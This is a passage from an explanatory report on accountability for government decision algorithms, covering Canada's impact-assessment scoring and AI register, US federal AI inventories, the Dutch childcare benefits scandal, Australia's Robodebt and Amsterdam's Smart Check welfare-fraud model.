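| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

A good mitigation score earns a discount:

- mitigation below 80% of 77: current score = raw impact score
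- mitigation of 80% or more: current score = raw impact score × 0.85

The current score, as a percentage of the 169-point maximum, determines the impact level. Suppose a department builds a system that ranks applications for a disability grant, and its risk answers total 90 points. That is 53% of the maximum, which makes it Level III. If the department scores 61 points for mitigation, or 79%, the current score stays at 90. With 62 points it passes 80%, which lowers the current score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system to Level II.

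The discount can lower a system by one level at most, and only if its raw score is near a boundary. A Level III system drops to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%. But one point of mitigation can change the department's duties considerably. The table lists the main duties from the April 2023 text of the directive. Under the amended version, the type of review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

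| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | A human | A human |
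| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Departments must also explain their decisions. At the lowest level, they need only post a general explanation of common results on a website. At the higher levels, they must give the client an explanation with any decision that refuses a benefit or service. At every level, they must tell clients how to challenge a decision.

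In the disability example, the extra mitigation point means a human no longer has to make the final decision and the head of the department no longer has to approve the system. One can reasonably argue that a department should get some credit for making a system safer, but it is odd that the credit removes other safeguards.

The weights are debatable too. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision gets 60 points, or 36%, which alone puts it only at Level II. Any real system would pick up points elsewhere, but it would need more than 25 of them before the rules required a human to decide. Consultation counts for so little that a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 of 77 for mitigation, or 87%, and get the full score reduction.

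If a department ignores the directive, the Treasury Board may take whatever measure it thinks appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. There is no fixed penalty. Departments therefore answer mostly to another part of the government, though the public can also read what they report.

### An assessment of an Employment Insurance system

Employment and Social Development Canada runs Employment Insurance, a benefit for people who have lost their jobs. When claims come up for recalculation, the department uses machine learning to identify those where recalculating would change nothing, so that officers can spend their time on the others.

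The published assessment, one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, is 20 pages long. Under capabilities, the department selected an option for analysing large data sets to categorise, process or triage content. Its answers produced a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, so mitigation did not lower it. A reduction would not have changed the system's impact level, which was already Level I, the lowest. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, but 30 of the 169 points in today's version would be 18%, which is also Level I.

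The assessment describes some safeguards. If a client asks about their file, officers proceed with the recalculation. A separate branch of the department reviews contentious issues that clients have not declared, and the process gives priority to active claims. Under the duties for the system's impact level, the form lists "None" for peer review, notice and analysis of effects on different groups.

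A low score is plausible for a tool that refuses nobody a benefit, but the tool could wrongly classify a claimant who is owed money as someone a recalculation would not help. The mistake is easy to reverse once somebody notices it, for example if she asks about her file. At Level I, however, the department does not have to tell her that software set the file aside, so she has no particular reason to ask.

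### Canada's register

Each impact assessment describes one system, so Canadians needed a register to see which systems exist. The government published its first register in November 2025. It called the register a "minimum viable product", a basic early version, and assembled it from documents it already had, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access-to-information requests.

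*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries in the federal AI register. The systems belonged to 42 organisations, out of more than 200 in the federal government. About 86% were for use by staff rather than the public, and many entries listed reduced workloads or cleared backlogs as expected benefits. Departments had built 43% of the systems and bought 38% from vendors, most often Microsoft. About 44% were still in development. Only 21% used personal information, although 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

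Register entries describe a system's capabilities and purpose, but usually not how staff learn to use it, how often it is wrong, or what an officer does with its output. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. Its entry barely mentions how officers review a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag leads to an automatic search or is one hint among many.

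The register also lacks an entry for Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to process visa applications. Lawyers have complained that officers relied on its summaries instead of full files and sent generic refusals. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. That may be correct, but rejected applicants have the same interest in how an officer used Chinook either way. The directive's definition serves such applicants better than a register of "AI" because it covers any technology that assists an official's judgement.

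Few entries mention a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate tracking project at Western University, which found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Translation programs and staff chatbots need no assessment because they make no administrative decisions, so departments may not have broken the rules in the other cases. But outsiders usually can't tell which tools are exempt and which are overdue for assessment, and New Yorkers have the same problem with employers.

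### Three years of American inventories

American federal agencies have published inventories for longer, so researchers can track how entries change over time. *Palimpsestic Accountability*, by Das and colleagues, compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiled.

| Release | Entries | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
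| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

The inventory grew fivefold, but individual systems were hard to track because OMB did not give entries lasting identification numbers and agencies renamed their systems. The researchers matched 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025 by comparing titles and descriptions. About 800 entries from 2024 had no match, and the researchers could not tell which of those systems agencies had abandoned and which they had renamed, merged or split.

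In 2024 agencies marked systems that could significantly affect people as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In 2025, under a new administration, OMB merged these into one category, "high-impact". The researchers matched 272 systems that had been in either of the old categories. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44 did not, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those 44. Agencies classified 16 of the 44 as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required a written reason. They classified the other 28 as "not high-impact", for which OMB required no reason, and 18 of those entries included none.

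The written reasons were often no better. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which repeated the official definition, for all 32 of its systems in the "presumed" category. PATTERN, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, appeared twice in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies left fewer required answers blank in 2025, but some removed details they had given in 2024. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. It left those questions blank in 2025, with no sign that the system had changed. The Department of Homeland Security also changed its answers about Hurricane Score, a tool for managing immigration cases. In 2024 it listed false positives and bias as sources of error and described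 a way to contest an outcome. In 2025 it listed only false positives and stated that the law ruled out appeals. It retired the tool in July 2026.

The changes varied by agency. Justice filled in many of the answers it had left blank the year before, while Veterans Affairs removed many it had given. How much a reader could learn therefore depended heavily on the agency. Canada plans to replace its first register by the end of 2026, and could lose information in the same way unless it keeps the old entries and links them to the new ones.

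### Do agencies score themselves low?

A department has a reason to score itself low, because a lower level means less work and fewer people who can say no. The Canadian tool makes this easy. An earlier online version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displayed the score and invited teams to use it as many times as they needed. The current instructions tell a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the system look safer. Because Level I requires no peer review, a system that is scored too low is also the least likely to get an outside check.

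The American reclassifications are the best evidence that agencies act on this incentive. In 44 of 272 cases the new label reduced the agency's duties, and few of the agencies explained the change properly. But agencies do not always minimise their duties. They kept 84% of the systems in the top category, where the duties are heaviest. Of 1,045 matched systems that had been in neither category in 2024, they did not give 143 the lowest classification in 2025.

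Some low scores may be honest. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, told members of parliament that people implementing it wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one (openparliament.ca). Without a standard, two careful officials could answer the same question differently, as the two offices did with PATTERN. Departments have an incentive to score their systems low, but the Canadian evidence doesn't establish that they cheat. To find out, someone independent would have to answer the same questions about the same systems and compare the scores.

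The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that peer reviewers examine the impact assessment as well as the system, and that a senior official approve the assessment. The current rules do require approval. This puts someone's reputation at stake, but the official who approves the assessment is normally the one who wants the system.

### Does an unread assessment change anything?

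Defenders of self-assessment can answer that its main benefit comes before publication. A team that must consider whether a decision is reversible, or whether clients can appeal, may add an appeal process it would otherwise have forgotten. This benefit doesn't depend on outside readers, and model cards were meant to help engineers in the same way.

There is a little evidence for this. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed existing assessment forms for imaginary AI systems. Some changed their views of the risks and of the experts' responsibility for them. But a student's opinion is much easier to change than a government system with a budget and a launch date. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, half the respondents reported that record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better. That survey concerned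 real workplaces, but not impact assessments in particular.

Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, but they have to publish only the final version. Publishing both would provide much better evidence of the questionnaire's effect, because readers could compare them to see whether a department had added safeguards in between. The comparison would not prove that the questionnaire caused the changes, but it would show which systems had not changed at all.

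Sceptics doubt that reflection is enough. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that without a forum, a company can write an assessment and do nothing to reduce the harm. That seems right about a team whose managers have already settled on a design. A team with time and money to spare may well improve its system after thinking through the questions, so reflection may be enough for some departments. But that is a weak reason to do without outside readers, who might catch what the team missed or preferred not to fix.

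Outsiders can also contribute before the design is fixed. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a pilot in San José, California, that tested cameras able to detect tents and lived-in vehicles as well as potholes. City staff were already working with researchers on an assessment that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope. This approach is closer to the original American proposal than to Canada's form, which mostly records consultations the department chose to hold.

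### What an affected person can do with an assessment

A client can learn from a published Canadian assessment that a system exists, which official is responsible for the programme, and what the system's impact level is. Ana's refusal letter did not mention a system. The client can use the impact level to work out what the department owes her. If a Level III system refused her a benefit and no human made the final decision, she can point to a specific breach. She can take the document to a lawyer, a journalist or her member of parliament, and use it to ask for more precise records about her own case.

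She will probably need that help, because the directive is an internal government rule and a breach does not automatically entitle her to a new decision, although her lawyer could cite it to argue that the procedure was unfair. Like a model card, the assessment contains nothing about her own case, so she also depends on the department's explanation and its logs. The 2024 proposals would help by requiring departments to log complaints and every time a human overrode the system, and to ensure that ways to challenge a decision are "timely, effective, and easy to access".

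The published documents may do little to help visa applicants in practice. Canada's immigration department uses a system, separate from Chinook, that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad by risk. The department has published the system's impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasise transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants were still guessing at the reasons for decisions and comparing their cases with those of strangers. They also suffered from long waits and uncertainty, harms that the assessment did not adequately capture.

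People who post on Reddit may be more frustrated than other applicants, and they were discussing immigration in general, so some of their complaints may not have been about the sorting system. But they usually asked why an officer had refused them or when they would hear back, and they could not have learned either from the assessment.

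## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and told them to repay their childcare benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to its answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

The authority used a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account and discriminated. People often blame this model for the scandal, but a high score led only to a check by a member of staff, and most of the financial damage came from what officials did after that check. The parents could turn to courts, an ombudsman and a parliament able to question ministers under oath, but it still took about ten years to stop the authority.

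### What the model did

Childcare allowance helps parents pay for childcare. The benefits department of the tax authority pays it in advance, and in the early years it often checked claims only long after paying them. In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim other Dutch benefits. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible, promised more checks before payment.

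*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, describes how the department used a self-learning model to pick out suspect applications for checking. The model was trained on correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff then reviewed the selected applications by hand and could ask for more documents. Amnesty International later reported that these reviewers were not told why the model had given an application a high score.

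The model therefore influenced who faced a check, but it did not set anyone's repayment. The data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. A foreign parent with a faultless application was more likely to face a check than a Dutch parent with the same application. This was unfair in itself, and the checks also caused harm.

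Many parents came under suspicion another way, through a team called CAF that the tax authority set up in 2013 to find childcare organisations that arranged fraud. If the team suspected an organisation, the benefits department could stop the allowance of every parent who used it. Officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, assuming without data that 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the department still pursued the parents.

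### What the law and officials did

The department followed an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year.

If a family received €10,000 towards a year's childcare but paid only €600 of its required €1,000 contribution, reclaiming the shortfall would have cost it €400. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the family owed the full €10,000, even though the money had already gone on childcare. Parents on low incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest repayment demands.

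Officials refused a personal payment plan to parents who they decided had acted with malice or gross negligence. The family in the example would then have to pay about €417 a month for two years, and if it couldn't, the authority could seize its car or force the sale of its home. According to memos from 2019, officials had rejected about two-thirds of requests for payment plans on these grounds, in many cases without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason was that the parents had been late to report that their childcare had ended.

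Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong. NL Times' *Parents faced unprecedented injustice years childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the authority stopped allowances without giving reasons. The authority was slow to handle objections and did not keep them separate from the official who had made the original decision. The department also had a financial motive, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments.

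No statute clearly required the department to pay either the full allowance or nothing. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut an allowance to zero when a parent had not paid their contribution. He answered that it could award a partial allowance and should judge each case on its merits. But he considered the strict, all-or-nothing reading "arguable", and the department chose it.

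### Lawyers, an ombudsman and journalists

A parent who got a demand could see only their own letter. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the childminding agency in the CAF 11 case, represented many of the agency's customers and could compare their letters. She had no power over the authority except through the courts, which for years had upheld its harshest rule. But in 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, condemned the way the authority had stopped the CAF 11 parents' allowances.

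In March of that year Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist in the department, wrote a memo acknowledging its mistakes and arguing for compensation. Nobody passed the memo to the minister. It emerged by chance in October 2020, after questions from the MP Pieter Omtzigt. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) relays a report by the broadcaster RTL that officials had suggested in 2019 leaving the memo out of the files to keep it out of answers to parliament and freedom-of-information requests, and that their superiors did not object.

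In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published his investigation into the treatment of 232 CAF 11 families, concluding that the authority had put the parents in an impossible position for a long time. He could obtain documents and criticise officials, but could not order them to act. A month later the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called "idiotic" under oath. His successor, Menno Snel, accepted his officials' view that CAF 11 was an isolated case and that parents could apply for damages individually. An ombudsman can get people redress without formal sanctions, as Bovens argues, but here the government could acknowledge the criticism and carry on as before.

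Journalists at RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* kept reporting on the case. In May 2019 they reported that the data protection authority was investigating claims of ethnic profiling at the tax office, and MPs demanded answers, according to Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). The following month Snel learned that officials had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters. Ministers had begun discussing the problem before then, so the progress was not entirely due to the press. But publicity and persistent MPs seem to have achieved more in a few months than the ombudsman's report had in almost two years.

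### The courts

The Council of State had much more power than the ombudsman, because it could overturn the authority's decisions. It also faced the problem early, in December 2012, when it upheld the full recovery of an allowance. Weekers had wanted parents in a similar case to pay only their missing contributions, but after the ruling his officials told him he had no legal alternative to full recovery, and he gave way.

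For years, the department cited the court's rulings as its reason for not changing course, while the court accepted the department's reading of the law. Judges dealt with one family at a time and relied heavily on files the authority had compiled. The inquiry found that the government had supplied incomplete or late information to achieve particular legal or political outcomes, and it named court files among the documents at issue. This made the judges' job harder, but even without the missing information they could see that a small error could cost a family a whole year's allowance.

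The court abandoned all or nothing in October 2019. That November an official advisory committee concluded that the CAF 11 approach involved institutional bias.

### The data protection authority

Unlike most of the other forums, the regulator could examine the tax authority's data and the model's indicators. It published its findings in July 2020. The tax authority should have deleted records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

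The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. It normally limits fines to €1 million per breach, but it set that policy aside because it considered the violations so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In April 2022 it imposed a second fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. About 270,000 people were on that list, many of them wrongly, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The tax authority's breaches included failing to properly involve its own data protection officer in an impact assessment, according to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022).

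These fines established that the authority had broken the law, but they can't have hurt it much. The finance ministry paid them, and Dutch fines go to the treasury, so the money stayed within the state and none of it went to the parents. Both fines also came after the government had stopped the practices that did the most damage.

### The parliamentary inquiry and the resignation

Parliament set up its inquiry in July 2020. The committee could demand government documents and question ministers and senior officials under oath, and it held its hearings over two weeks that November. In its report of 17 December, it blamed the government, the courts and parliament itself for breaching basic principles of the rule of law. Chris van Dam, the committee's chair, said ministers and top officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm (Van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris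 van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*).

Even this committee received some documents late or incomplete. Its remit also excluded the risk model's use of nationality, the blacklists, and the conduct of junior officials. The most thorough public account of the scandal therefore mostly covers what ministers and senior officials knew and explains little about how the algorithm worked.

The committee could not punish anyone, but parliament could remove the government. Snel had already resigned in December 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due that March. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and formed another government after his party won. Public prosecutors had decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The cabinet's resignation acknowledged collective failure, but it had few consequences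 for Rutte and did not get any parent their money back.

A second parliamentary inquiry, into anti-fraud policy more broadly, reported in February 2024. Its main conclusion, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

### Compensation in 2026

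The government pays every recognised victim at least €30,000, and parents who lost more can claim additional damages. Official figures from the Tweede Kamer for the end of 2025 show how large the compensation operation has become.

| | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 |
| Average payment after a full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Total cost of the operation so far | about €6.9 billion |
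| Objections still undecided | 8,703 |
| Court orders to decide a case by a deadline | 17,937 |
| Court deadlines missed | 14,083 |

Payments under the minimum scheme and the full assessments came to only about €1.7 billion of the total. The rest covered other expenses, including debt relief, support for families and administration. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed additional damages, and 3,300 had received a settlement or decision.

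The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister in charge of compensation. In September she told parliament that one foundation handling claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675 to meet the target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The courts can do little to speed this up. On 2 December the Council of State found that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual losses, and kept its standard limit of two weeks (Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026)).

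The scheme may also have compensated people who were not victims. Seven sources close to the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The government is not reclaiming the money. If the sources are right, nearly half the officially recognised parents were not victims, and their cases delayed help for those who were. But officials had also turned away 14,805 parents at the initial check whom they had recognised as victims by March 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer. A stricter scheme would have saved money but would probably have rejected more real victims, whom the state had already refused to believe once.

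Some of the harm is hard to repair with money. Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, whose daughters had gone into foster care, were the first witnesses at the second inquiry. In February 2024 they were still fighting to get their children back, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Both girls were home by September 2026, but the government had postponed a promised review of all such cases, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

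On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The same day the Council of State ordered the benefits office to disclose more when parents suspect that it wrongly labelled them grossly negligent (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*, 2026). Seven years after the government promised to put things right, some parents still can't find out what is in its records about them.

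### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government produced false debts with much simpler software. Benefit recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015 the scheme known as Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the year, and compared the result with those reports. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A man is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500. He then finds a job, leaves the benefit, and earns A$26,000 in the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no work. At that income he was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so he appears to owe

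13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850

although he owes nothing. He had to disprove the debt himself, perhaps by finding payslips from years before.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against it. The government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish those rulings, so other recipients could not rely on them. Deanna Amato sued the government after it pursued her for one of these debts, and in November 2019 it conceded that averaging alone could not prove she owed anything. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred several people for possible civil or criminal action.

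The government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in a class-action settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A separate investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Penalties for those still in the service included fines and demotions, but two former department heads had left and faced no penalties. In 2025 the national anti-corruption commission reversed an earlier decision and agreed to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

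### Was the algorithm to blame?

In the Dutch case, most of the system would have remained in place without the model. The tax authority was already reclaiming whole allowances before 2013, and the CAF team chose childcare organisations to investigate, after which officials pursued their customers as a group. If the authority had kept the model but reclaimed only missing contributions, the family in the earlier example would have owed €400. The model had more influence on who suffered, because it exposed foreign parents to a punitive system more often. In Australia, the software was a more direct cause of harm because its formula created false debts. But any official could follow the arithmetic, and officials chose the formula despite a legal warning. Automation let the government send out far more demands than its staff could have checked.

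Human review is a common remedy for bad algorithms, but it did not protect parents in the Dutch system because the reviewers worked under the same rules and were looking for errors. An impact assessment of the model could have caught the use of nationality, but it might also have counted manual review as a safeguard. Judges can stop a risk model altogether, as a Dutch court did in 2020 with SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, but stopping the benefits model would not have changed the repayment rule.

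The partial allowance that the State Advocate described in 2009 was the safeguard most likely to have prevented the Dutch debts. The benefits department could have adopted it without a new law, at least until the courts endorsed the strict reading. Ministers had another chance in 2014, when Wiebes supported his officials' proposal to reclaim only the missing contribution, but he dropped it after officials at the social affairs ministry, which set the policy, opposed it. The cabinet did not introduce proportionate repayments until December 2019, when it did so by decree. Parliament could have acted earliest. Advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases in 2004, but parliament passed the law without one.

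To avoid cutting off whole groups of parents, the department would have had to give each parent reasons and a chance to reply before stopping payments. Proportionate repayment alone would not have prevented these cutoffs. Nobody would have needed to understand the model to apply either safeguard.

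## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam spent about four years trying to build a fraud model without the faults of earlier Dutch systems. Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) scored applications for welfare, the benefit of last resort, and picked out those that needed investigation. The city followed most of the advice then available on responsible AI. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city to stop in March 2022, but it continued until November 2023, when it abandoned the project because a live pilot had not ruled out discrimination.

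### SyRI and the algorithm register

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was coming to light. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that public bodies such as the tax authority and municipalities sent personal data to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a list of risk indicators, such as a couple who live together but report different addresses. It then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and passed them to the social affairs ministry for a closer look.

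Six organisations, including the country's largest trade union federation, sued the state. The government had refused to show parliament the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would exploit it, and did not show it to the judges either. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it held that the law did not fairly balance this aim against the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", according to Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

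Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that the SyRI judgment was limited to the circumstances of the case. It did not ban governments from scoring people for fraud. Still, Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that many municipal councils began to question similar local systems. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

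Secrecy was the easiest of SyRI's faults to fix. Amsterdam opened a public register of its algorithms in September 2020, and a national register followed in 2022. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists the data the model used, the staff who checked its output, the impact assessments and a contact address. The city also mentioned the model on the welfare application form and let applicants opt out, though none did. Unlike Ana, applicants could therefore find out about the system.

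### The technical safeguards

Normally a caseworker read each application and decided whether to send it to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to make the caseworker's initial decision instead, with less bias, fewer investigations and a higher share of investigations that found errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

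The city chose an *interpretable model* so that staff could see why an application scored highly and notice a bad reason. It used an "explainable boosting machine", which in its simplest form adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information:

total = starting value + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Here *x*₁ might be the applicant's assets and *x*₂ the number of addresses on file, and each *f* is a curve that anyone with the model can plot. A standard conversion turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the city flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The curves show how much an extra address adds to the score, but not whether it should add anything.

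To prevent direct discrimination, the developers excluded gender, nationality and age from the model's 15 inputs. They also left out postcodes and other likely proxies, which are facts that look neutral but are closely associated with a particular group. But several permitted inputs can together reveal the excluded information. The developers also trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and if caseworkers had misjudged one group more often, the model could have learned to repeat their mistakes.

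*Bias tests* were meant to catch whatever got through. The city had to choose a measure first, and the choice mattered a good deal. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
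| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the others. As in the COMPAS dispute, no correction could equalise all the measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

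That choice is defensible, but it protects applicants less than it seems to. On these figures, about 53% of the Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with about 40% of the others. If the non-Dutch figure had fallen from 17.7% to 13.7% and nothing else had changed, the model would have met the standard but still wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

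The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and specialists re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

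### Correction by reweighting

The developers knew the city would cancel the project if they could not remove the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. This is called *reweighting*. In its usual form, each case gets the weight

weight = (group's share of cases × outcome's share of cases) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose there are 100 past cases, half of them involving people with a Western nationality. Investigators found problems in 20 of the 50 Western cases and 30 of the 50 non-Western ones.

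| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, problem | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Western, no problem | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, problem | 30 | 0.83 | 25 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |

After weighting, cases with a problem account for half of each group's total weight, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with a non-Western nationality as warning signs. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same way.

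In tests, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and the city measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports later discovered that the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had never tested for, had widened.

Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city on its AI systems, predicted this kind of problem. He wrote to officials that the model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or only those in certain neighbourhoods. A city can test such combinations, but it soon has the same problem with small groups that New York's auditors had.

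### Outside review and human checks

Reviewers were supposed to notice legal and ethical problems that the developers had missed. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

Staff had to check every flag using a flowchart of six questions. One question was whether the three facts that had contributed most to the score clearly pointed to a problem. The flowchart was a precaution against simply trusting the score. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes such trust as a predictable habit among fraud examiners that pilots should test for. In the benefits scandal, the reviewers had not known why the model picked an application.

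*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), a legal analysis by the vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, concludes that staff had enough discretion that the score probably didn't decide cases by itself. But Çapkurt could not establish whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had selected them. Dutch case law, drawing on the SyRI judgment, requires an authority to be able to explain this. The model was interpretable, which made an explanation possible, but applicants would have benefited only if someone gave it to them.

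### The council that said no

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on welfare and work. Officials presented Smart Check to it in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

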